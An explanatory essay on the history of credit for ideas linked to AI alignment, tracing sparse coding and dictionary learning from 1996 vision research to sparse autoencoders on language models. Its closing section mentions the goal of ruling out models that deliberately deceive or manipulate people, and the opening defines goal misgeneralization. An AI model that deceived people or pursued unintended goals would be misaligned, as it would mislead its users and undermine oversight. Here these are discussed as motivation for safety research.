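# Machine-learning precursors of three ideas credited to the AI alignment community

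## What would make an idea the alignment community's own?

AI alignment is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. The alignment community consists of researchers who give that goal as the reason for their work. They work at companies, nonprofits and universities, and many write on web forums such as the Alignment Forum. For years they were a marginal group within machine learning, and their supporters now point to a few widely used ideas as proof that the early work was worthwhile.

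Three of those ideas resemble or build on older mainstream research. Sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that break a larger network's internal activity into parts a person can name, build on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, as preference-based reinforcement learning did before it. Goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal nobody intended, resembles shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer only in training.

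Who gets credit for these ideas matters to an argument about research funding. If alignment researchers came up with them, then worrying about future AI has produced things that ordinary machine learning did not. If the ideas were already in print, the case for funding alignment research has to rest on something else, such as speed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that charities tied to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes sparse autoencoders. They also collect public complaints from established researchers that newcomers to this field keep reinventing existing tools.

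### Some vocabulary from machine learning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of learned numbers W (the weights), adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

h = f(Wx + b)

The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input, and each entry is the activity of one unit, or neuron. A large language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text, computes an activation vector at every layer for every token. These vectors often have thousands of entries.

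Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. Much current work therefore looks for concepts in directions that span multiple neurons, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines a "feature" as a direction in the space of activations. One can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a vector of length one that points along the feature. If a layer has two neurons and a feature lies along (0.6, 0.8), an activation vector of (3, 4) contains the feature at strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The vector (4, −3) contains none of it, although the first neuron is more active there, so that neuron's activation alone doesn't show how strongly the feature is present.

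Reinforcement learning concerns a program, called the agent, that learns by acting. At each step t the agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a number r_t, the reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run: s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on to the end. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected total reward over a trajectory as large as possible,

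E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same scheme fits a language model. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is the trajectory. Often the reward comes only at the end, as a single score for the whole answer.

Somebody has to supply that reward. In chess this is easy because the rules define a win. Nobody can write down a formula for a tactful reply, so researchers use methods that learn from human judgments instead.

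Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recognizer trained on recordings of adults encounters distribution shift when children start using it. Training lowers a model's average error on the training data but does not directly constrain its behaviour on other data. Two models with identical training scores can therefore behave quite differently when the data changes.

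### Originating, accelerating and relabelling

A community originates an idea if it publishes the core method or claim first. It accelerates an idea if it makes the idea work at a larger scale than others had, or gets it adopted sooner than others would have. It relabels an idea if it gives the idea a new name without adding a method, a result or a distinction. A new name alone does not prove relabelling, because the people who coined it may also have accelerated the idea, for example by getting the method to work on models a thousand times larger.

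An old method put to a new use fits none of these definitions well. Mechanistic interpretability is an example. Chris Olah, then at the AI company OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 for the study of circuits, groups of connected units that carry out some task inside a network. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, then the dominant technique, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe judge the programme new and important within computer vision, but they argue that when it moved to language models in 2021, its goals and methods continued what researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already doing.

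The fairest way to handle such cases is to consider the method and its new use separately. Whoever published the method keeps the credit for it. Who first tried the new use, and what they found, is a separate question, because it may have been far from obvious that the method would work there. Sparse autoencoders need this treatment, since the mathematics is decades old and its application to large language models is recent.

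### Why precursors are to be expected

Historians and sociologists of science give good reasons to think that almost any idea has a precursor. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) observed that the history of science records thousands of instances in which scientists working independently made similar discoveries, sometimes at nearly the same moment and sometimes years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. Merton called such cases "multiples" and pointed out that historians, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all arrived at the theory of multiples itself in the preceding century and a half. In 1961 he had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). That stronger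 claim is hard to test, because when a discovery was made only once, publicity may have stopped others from making it independently.

Names are also a poor guide to origins. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law as a joke, since he was building on Merton's work. According to the University of Chicago's *The statistician in the library*, his interest began when he opened a 1920s mathematics journal in a library and found principles related to his own doctoral thesis. They had been stated some four decades before his thesis and apparently lost since. He attributed this to a tendency to read recent literature and not look far back.

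If precursors are this common, finding one for RLHF or sparse autoencoders is weak evidence that someone merely relabelled an earlier idea, since we would expect to find one whether or not they had. It is more useful to look at how similar the precursor was to the later work and what happened between the two publications.

Merton's argument also implies that acceleration is valuable in itself. He rejected the assumption that a discovery enters science simply by being made. Some published findings go unnoticed until somebody uncovers or rediscovers them, and a finding is more likely to be noticed if several people announce it. On this view, later discoverers still contribute even though they weren't first. This is a reason to be slower to dismiss a group that brought a neglected idea into general use, but not to credit it with originating the idea.

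### Four tests

Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Had someone outside the alignment community already published the core of the idea?
2. Did the later authors know of that work, and did they say so?
3. What does the later work contain that the earlier work lacked?
4. Who else was already working on the idea when its use began to spread?

Dates can settle who published an idea first only once people agree on the idea's core, and they tend to disagree about that. For example, "learning from people's judgments" is an old idea, but "fitting a deep neural network to people's comparisons of short clips" is much newer. A critic will favour the broad description and a defender the narrow one, so the core of each idea needs to be stated before the search for precursors begins. Even then, the familiar citation may be the wrong one. Saphra and Wiegreffe document this for activation patching,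 a technique in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two papers had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Acknowledgment of earlier work is easy to check but harder to interpret. A citation proves that the authors knew of the work, but a missing citation could reflect ignorance, carelessness or a wish to look original. The date of the acknowledgment also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, states that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding and dictionary learning. That is good evidence that the method descends from this work and that the field accepts this in 2026, but we need the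 original papers to establish what the people who first trained these networks on language models knew.

The work on induction heads is an example of a real addition. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. By 2019, NLP researchers had catalogued individual heads with predictable behaviour. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "B" after "ABABA". Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise sceptical of the newcomers' originality, say this went beyond the existing work because it explained how pairs of heads interact.

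The question of who else was at work is the hardest, because it asks what would have happened without the alignment researchers. Published papers give part of the answer. NLP researchers had been interested in sparse encodings since at least 2018, so alignment researchers were not alone in that area. But a list of papers cannot show whether their authors would have reached the same result, or how soon. Merton raised this difficulty about multiple discoveries in general. Scientists who worked on a problem and failed are usually missing from the record, so nobody knows how many people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. The claim that someone else would have done it therefore needs evidence, such as a rival group that had already partly developed the same method.

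### Who counts as a member

All of this assumes that we can tell the alignment community's work from everyone else's. In interpretability, the boundary was fairly clear at first. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers were publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and had their own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) by 2020. The mechanistic interpretability community developed separately, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only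 workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

The quarrel over credit followed when the newcomers began to appear at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents. Others used words such as "reinvent" and "rediscover". These complaints were mostly social media posts, so they show that there was resentment but not how often the newcomers missed earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also not neutral, since both have published on the NLP side and cite their own papers as part of its history. But they consulted Olah and Nanda, and they credit the mechanistic community with the whole field's new popularity.

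Their rule sorts papers by the lead authors' background rather than by method. A paper belongs to the mechanistic side if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the associated alignment community, and to the NLP side if they have close ties to interpretability research at the ACL. The rule suits their subject because by then the two groups' methods overlapped too much to distinguish the groups. A rule based on stated motive would classify some researchers differently. A linguist who takes up interpretability at the ACL and later comes to fear AI catastrophe is an alignment researcher by motive and an NLP researcher by background. The reverse is true of someone who arrived through an alignment training programme and stayed out of curiosity.

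An author's employer does not settle whether an idea is the alignment community's own. Much of the later work on all three ideas came from universities or from commercial laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A safety team's paper may also improve a product, and its authors may disagree about why they wrote it. Authorship has also become mixed. The survey by Barez and colleagues, for example, has 27 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, including Saphra. Its stated subject is interpretability for AI safety, so it counts as alignment work under the motive test, but several of its authors became known for their work in NLP.

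A narrower rule, which admitted only people at organizations devoted to alignment, would take away most of the community's claim to RLHF, because that work needed the laboratories' models and money. A wider rule would give the community too much. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute social responsibility and curiosity to both interpretability communities, and concern about catastrophic risk to many on the mechanistic side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite them for a stronger claim, that the goal of AI safety united both communities. If that were so, the NLP precursors would be alignment work too, and there would be nothing left to dispute.

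Classifying a paper by the motive its lead authors stated when they wrote it avoids both extremes. It also works outside interpretability, where researchers can't be sorted by their ties to ACL. But authors may leave their motives out of a conference paper, or adopt a label because it attracts students and grants, as Saphra and Wiegreffe say happened with "mechanistic". A statement of purpose is therefore better evidence if it predates the funding.

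## How did dictionary learning work, and who had applied it to language models by 2021?

The kind of dictionary learning that reached language models began as a theory about the brain. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, each cover a small patch of the visual field, respond most to edges at a certain angle, and pick up detail at a certain scale. Other researchers had tried to produce units with all three properties by training learning algorithms on photographs, but none had obtained a full set.

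Olshausen and Field, both in Cornell University's psychology department, thought the explanation lay in the images themselves. They conjectured that natural scenes have sparse structure, meaning that it takes a large stock of elements to describe all scenes but only a few elements to describe any one of them. They wrote a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φ:

I ≈ a_1φ_1 + a_2φ_2 + a_3φ_3 + …

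The patterns are the same for every image, while the weights a_1, a_2 and so on change from one image to the next. Olshausen and Field looked for the patterns and weights that minimize a cost with two parts:

E = (squared difference between image and reconstruction) + λ[S(a_1) + S(a_2) + …]

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²). These functions penalize activity less when it is concentrated in a few weights than when it is spread over many. For example, the weights (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but with S(a) = |a| the penalty is 5 for the first pair and 7 for the second. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

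Most later work uses S(a) = |a|, known as the L1 penalty. If x is the data vector, D is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and a is the list of weights (the code), the cost becomes

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

### A worked example

Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

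A plane has two dimensions, so this dictionary of three directions is overcomplete, and different codes can reconstruct the same point. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three weights does not move the reconstructed point. Suppose the data point is (2, 0) and the weights cannot be negative. Then every code of the form (2 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0 reconstructs the point exactly, including (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10). The L1 penalty for these codes is 2 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, where the code is (2, 0, 0) and only d_1 is active.

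The ban on negative weights can change the code. The point (0.5, 0.87) equals d_1 + d_2, so its non-negative code is (1, 1, 0), with a penalty of 2. If we allow negative weights, the code (0, 0, −1) gives the same point with a penalty of 1. If we treat the directions as concepts, the first code means that the first two concepts are present, and the second means that the opposite of the third is present. Much of the work on language uses non-negative weights so that a concept can't be present in a negative amount.

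When the objective allows some reconstruction error, the L1 penalty also makes the active weights a little too small. For the point (2, 0) and active weight a, the objective is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the weight is 1.8 instead of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and later users of sparse autoencoders put a lot of work into correcting it.

### Learning the directions from data

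In the example we knew the directions in advance. Olshausen and Field had to learn them, and they did so by alternating between two steps. In the first step they held the patterns fixed and found the best weights for each image patch. In the second they held the weights fixed and moved each pattern slightly in the direction

average of a_i × (I − reconstruction)

This moves each pattern towards what was missing from the reconstructions that used it. They also adjusted the patterns' lengths during training. Without some control on length, the loss could fall without the weights becoming any sparser, because longer patterns need smaller weights.

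They first tried the algorithm on artificial images built from known elements, and it recovered those elements even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 patterns, which started as random noise, on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had turned into small, edge-like shapes at various positions, angles and scales. These were fairly similar to the patterns that simple cells respond to but less elongated, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2 for the cells.

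Nothing in the cost function refers to edges, so the experiment was good evidence that sparseness and accuracy together are enough to produce the main properties of simple cells. It was weaker evidence about how the brain produces them. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that several other algorithms based on similar principles might give the same patterns, and that their own algorithm did not explain why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction.

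Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on the overcomplete case, which they defined as having more code elements than the input's effective number of dimensions. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 numbers, more than the 192 patterns of the first experiment. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar and the researchers had filtered out the finest detail, so the patches varied in fewer than 256 independent ways. We therefore can't tell whether the dictionary was overcomplete just by counting pixels.

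Work on language models later changed the role of neurons in this set-up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that in the original theory, images were the data and biological neurons were the sparse elements. In language-model research, the activations of artificial neurons are the data, and the sparse elements are features that researchers have to infer from them.

### K-SVD

Engineers took up sparse coding for compressing and cleaning up signals, and they looked for better ways of learning the dictionary. One of the best known is K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006. In place of the L1 penalty it has a fixed limit T on how many directions each data vector may use. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

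1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a code for each data vector. This is usually a greedy search. It selects the direction with the largest dot product (ignoring sign) with the part of the vector still unexplained, refits the weights of all the directions selected so far, and continues until it has T of them.
2. Take one direction and gather the data vectors whose codes use it. Subtract the contributions of all the other directions from each of these vectors, so that what remains is the part this direction has to explain.
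3. Replace the direction with the one that fits those remainders best, and update its weights at the same time. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition (the "SVD" of the name), gives the best answer to this small problem in one go.
4. Do the same for every other direction in turn, then return to the first step.

The "K" in K-SVD refers to K-means, a method that sorts data into K clusters and represents each item by the centre of its cluster. K-means is the special case of dictionary learning in which every data vector uses exactly one direction, with a weight of 1.

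Olshausen and Field also alternated between updating the codes and the dictionary, but they adjusted all the patterns in small steps while keeping the weights fixed. K-SVD usually needs fewer rounds because each update is the best one available. But every round needs a separate search for each data vector, which is slow when there are billions of them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites K-SVD as a classical method related to its own, and other researchers revived the algorithm for language models in 2025.

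### What compressed sensing guarantees

Even if we already know the dictionary, we can't be sure of finding the right code. If the data vector has n numbers and the dictionary has m > n directions, x = Da has infinitely many solutions, just as the three directions in the plane gave infinitely many codes for one point. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's first full paper on sparse autoencoders, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe the task as recovering a long list of numbers from a short one. This is possible only because most of the numbers in the long list are zero. Even then, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently.

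Compressed sensing is the theory of when the exact code with the smallest L1 penalty, which a computer can find quickly, is also the sparsest exact code. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho developed much of it in the mid-2000s, with medical scanners and other measuring devices in mind.

The simplest guarantee depends on the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest dot product (ignoring sign) between any two different directions of length one. If a code has k non-zero weights and

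k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then it is the unique sparsest code for its data vector, and minimizing the L1 penalty will find it. In our plane, any two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so μ = 0.5 and the limit is 1.5. The guarantee covers codes with one active direction and no others. The example bears this out: once we allowed negative weights, the L1 penalty replaced the code (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, −1).

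Coherence gives a pessimistic limit because it depends on the single worst pair of directions. Stronger theorems require only that every small group of directions be close to perpendicular, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Directions chosen at random satisfy it with high probability if

n ≥ C × k log(m/k)

where C is a constant. With 10,000 directions and 20 active at a time, k log(m/k) is about 124. A few hundred dimensions may then be enough to store and recover a code with 10,000 entries. If the data contain some noise, the recovered code will be slightly wrong, by an amount proportional to the noise.

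This theory makes it plausible that a layer of a neural network can hold many more features than it has neurons, and that someone could read them from its activations. It doesn't guarantee that any particular method will work. A language model's activations may not be sparse in any dictionary, and the directions for related concepts may lie close together, which raises the dictionary's coherence. The theorems also assume the dictionary is known. When an algorithm learns the dictionary and the codes together, the problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm can settle on a dictionary that small changes won't improve but that is far from the best one.

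### The first sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder, few units of that layer are active at once, and its activations serve as the code:

a = f(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Da + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The columns of D play the same role as the dictionary in sparse coding. Sparse coding finds the code by solving a separate optimization problem for each data vector. The encoder instead computes the code in a single step, using weights learned from all the data, which is much faster but less exact.

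The three directions in the plane illustrate the loss of accuracy. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction and then replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). For the point (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0), which is correct. For the point (0.5, 0.87), they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the correct non-negative code is (1, 1, 0). The encoder's code uses the right directions, but its coefficients are half as large as they should be because d_1 and d_2 point partly away from each other. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the code for this point but make the code for (2, 0) wrong.

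Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained networks of this general kind by 2006. Many students learned the method from lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote for a course at Stanford University around 2011. Ng's version sets a target for how active each hidden unit should be on average over the training data, for example 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for a unit with average activity r and target ρ is

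ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

This is zero when r equals ρ and grows as the difference between them increases. In the notes, an autoencoder with 100 hidden units learned edge detectors from 10 × 10 pixel image patches, much as Olshausen and Field's algorithm had done.

In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey at the University of Toronto introduced the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest hidden activations and sets the others to zero. The researcher can therefore choose the number of active units directly. The method uses no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

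These early autoencoders were mainly meant to learn good features from raw data, which a classifier could then use. Few people used them to explain what another, already trained network had learned. That use developed largely in research on language.

### From images to words

Before transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), NLP researchers usually represented each word by a fixed vector of a few hundred numbers, computed from the contexts the word appeared in. Words with similar meanings therefore got similar vectors, but people can rarely interpret the individual numbers.

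In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues used sparse coding to make word vectors easier to interpret. They minimized the usual reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with a small extra term to keep the dictionary's entries from growing, and also tried non-negative codes. Their dictionaries had 10 or 20 times as many directions as the original vectors had dimensions. For GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, they went from 300 numbers per word to 3,000, of which 91% were zero. An average word therefore still had about 270 active directions, so the codes were not especially sparse.

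Faruqui and colleagues ran a word-intrusion test to find out whether the new dimensions meant more to people. They took the four words that scored highest on one dimension, added an intruder that scored low on it, and asked three judges to spot the intruder. This should be easy if the dimension stands for something coherent. In one example, the intruder was "identity" and the other words were "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Over 100 questions for each kind of vector, the judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones.

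The gain is substantial, although the original vectors also did much better than chance. The sparse vectors also raised the average score on seven tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text, from 71.0 to 75.2. Faruqui and colleagues took the term "overcomplete" from Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, which they cited, so the idea clearly came from there.

In a 2018 paper, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered a reason why sparse coding should work on words. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted sum of separate vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie", for instance, combines vectors for a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of fastening. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition" and used sparse coding to separate them. Their dictionary had about 2,000 directions for vectors of 300 dimensions, and each word could use at most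 five directions. This is close to the later claim that language models store more features than they have dimensions, but it concerns a fixed table of word vectors rather than a network's internal activity as it processes text.

In the same year, Anant Subramanian and colleagues became the first to use a sparse autoencoder for this purpose. They passed existing word vectors through a variant of the k-sparse autoencoder, and human judges found the resulting dimensions much easier to interpret than the originals. So by 2018, researchers outside the alignment community had used a sparse autoencoder to make a learned representation of language readable.

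In 2019, Juexiao Zhang and colleagues returned to non-negative sparse coding. They learned a set of "word factors", merged those that were nearly identical, and could give most of the rest a sensible name. Olshausen, one of the inventors of the visual theory, was a co-author.

*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) solved the naming problem differently. It built the dictionary from the vectors of 3,000 real words, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as the past tense, so each direction had a label from the start. The code for "carbon" includes 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.30 of "fossil" and 0.13 of "wood". With about 20 active directions per word, the codes did slightly better than the original vectors at classifying film reviews (86.5% against 85.4%). But their accuracy on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" fell from 88% to 20%, so readable codes can lose a lot of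 information that another task needs.

Adly Templeton wrote that paper at Williams College before 2021, and its stated aim was to make NLP models interpretable. Templeton later took this experience with sparse coding of language to Anthropic, an AI safety company, and became a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Dictionary learning on a transformer

In older methods, a word has the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer, a word's vector changes from layer to layer as the network takes in the surrounding text. In June 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied sparse coding to these changing vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Facebook AI Research and New York University.

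They criticized probes, the standard tool at the time. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. It can confirm that the network represents something the researcher already had in mind, but it can't reveal anything unexpected. Dictionary learning needs no labels. The paper presents the method as a way to visualize transformers and gives no motive related to the risks of advanced AI, so by the test of stated motive it falls outside the alignment community.

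The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It learns by filling in missing words and does not write text from left to right as a chatbot does. The version they used has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to what it received, so something that an early layer writes can persist in later ones. For this reason Yun and colleagues pooled the vectors from the different layers and learned a single dictionary for all of them. Each vector x has the form

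x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

where Φ is the dictionary, α is a sparse, non-negative code and ε is a small error. They called the columns of Φ "transformer factors".

They trained the dictionary with the alternating scheme from 1996. At each step, they found the codes for 200 vectors with a fast algorithm called FISTA, then updated the dictionary once. They gave frequent tokens less weight so that words such as "the" would not dominate the result. The 200,000 steps took about two days on one consumer graphics card and used roughly 40 million vectors, compared with the 8 billion Anthropic used to train its 2023 autoencoders.

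They interpreted each factor by looking at the words and contexts in which it was most active. They then averaged its 1,000 highest activations at each layer to see where in the network it mattered. This gave a curve across the layers for each factor, and the factors fell into three groups.

Some factors are most active in the early layers and usually pick out one meaning of one word, such as "mind" as a noun or "Park" as a name. One factor responds to the word "left". At the input to the first layer, its strongest examples mix several meanings, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By the fourth layer, "left" has the sense of leaving in all of them.

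Other factors respond to phrases and sentence patterns, and grow stronger in later layers. One responds when a text gives a measurement in two units, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". Of the 200 examples that activate it most strongly at each layer, none fit this pattern at layer 6, but 64.5% do at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another factor responds to reports of something unfortunate, such as an injury or a fire.

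A few factors depend on much longer stretches of text. Yun and colleagues describe one that detects repetition and another that detects the opening of a biography. They identified these by hand, because the curves look the same as those for sentence patterns. They then hid random tokens to see which ones the factor's activity depended on. For the biography factor, the important tokens included dates of birth, names and occupations. The repetition factor is less convincing, because one of the passages listed for it in the appendix is a novel's plot summary in which the repetition is hard to see.

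In the most precise test, Yun and colleagues gathered sentences containing the word "left" from the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have marked every word's part of speech. They tested how well the activation of the single "left" factor at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses. The table gives precision (the share of words labelled as verbs that were verbs), recall (the share of the verbs that the method found) and F1, which combines the two.

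| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron part-of-speech tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| One factor's activation at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

It is impressive that the activation of one factor, learned without labels, matches a version of BERT trained for the task. But the result covers only one word, for which the researchers already had a suitable factor, and the 0.2-point lead over BERT is too small to mean much. They also needed labelled examples to set the activation threshold for classifying the word as a verb.

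A second test used edited sentences. One factor seemed to respond to strings of adjectives, and its activation was 9.5 on a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. Replacing those adjectives with other positive ones gave 9.2, with negative ones 8.2, and with neutral ones 6.2. An unrelated sentence gave zero. Yun and colleagues took this to confirm that the factor tracks consecutive adjectives. The drop for neutral words suggests that it also responds to strong opinions, so their label is probably incomplete.

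### How big was the dictionary?

How much Yun and colleagues anticipated depends partly on how many factors, or directions, their dictionary had, which they did not report. They write that a dictionary "typically" has more directions than the vectors have dimensions, which would make it overcomplete. Their appendix on training lists the 768 dimensions, the penalty and the number of steps, but not the number of factors. The workshop version omits it too. The highest-numbered factor they discuss is 322, which is consistent with either more or fewer than 768 factors.

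Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Yun and colleagues found an "undercomplete" set of features, and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the method "non-overcomplete". Neither description includes a number. If these descriptions are correct, the 2021 dictionary could not have separated more features than the model has dimensions, which is what researchers who believe in superposition want to do. If the dictionary was overcomplete, Yun and colleagues had already done this, and less of the later work was new.

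A dictionary doesn't have to be overcomplete to be informative. One dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had only as many features as the layer had neurons (512), and it still contained readable features, including one for Arabic text and one for text in capitals. However, a dictionary of that size may merge concepts that a larger one would keep apart.

People interested in mechanistic interpretability noticed the 2021 paper. *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a blog post written when Anthropic had published results only on toy models, called it the most promising work in the area. The blogger had adapted the code for GPT-style models and reported that in practice it used every other layer.

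### What the 2021 paper did not attempt

Yun and colleagues' tests all changed BERT's input text and measured how a factor responded, and none changed a factor inside the network to measure the effect on BERT's predictions. The experiment on "left" therefore shows that the information is present at layer 4 and easy to read there, but BERT might make little use of the factor when it fills in a missing word. Testing this would require removing the factor from the activation vector, or adding more of it, and then running the remaining layers.

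Yun and colleagues also did not measure how much of BERT's ability the dictionary captured. They could have done so by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model got at predicting words. A dictionary could contain many readable factors and still miss most of what the network is doing. They also named the factors themselves from the strongest examples, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had asked judges to find intruders without telling them what a dimension was supposed to mean. Yun and colleagues put the factors on a public website so that readers could look beyond the selected cases. This made the labels easier to check but did not establish how many of the factors had a clear meaning.

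## What did alignment researchers add when they took up sparse autoencoders?

In September 2022, fifteen months after Yun and colleagues published their work on BERT, a team based mainly at Anthropic gave a reason to use a much bigger dictionary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested that neural networks store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they called superposition. If this happens, only an overcomplete dictionary, one with more entries than the layer has dimensions, can list all the features.

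### Superposition in small networks

Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is less than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

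h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters marked as important.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the network without the ReLU stores the five most important features and drops the rest. The full network does the same if every feature is always active. When features are active less often, it stores more than five. At first, pairs of features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and as activity falls further, the features form more complicated arrangements.

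A network can store two features in a single number with little error if both are rarely active. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network could store the first feature and always guess the average value of the second, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store both with opposite signs, as h = x_1 − x_2, and read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It then makes mistakes only when both are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3. If p is 0.1, sharing the number cuts the error from 0.031 to 0.003. If both features are always active, sharing raises it from 0.083 to 0.333. Sharing gives the lower error when p is below 4/7.

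Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp switches in their trained networks. They also showed that a network can compute with features stored in superposition. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features, which would take two neurons per feature without superposition.

These experiments prove that superposition can arise through ordinary training. They are weaker evidence that it arises in language models, because the experimenters chose sparse data and a narrow layer, which favour superposition. The experimenters said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

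### The safety argument for a complete list

The team wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. A complete list of the model's features would help, because researchers could check what each one does, including those they had not thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues expected the list to include features for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too, but they hoped to show that these features play no part in certain circuits.

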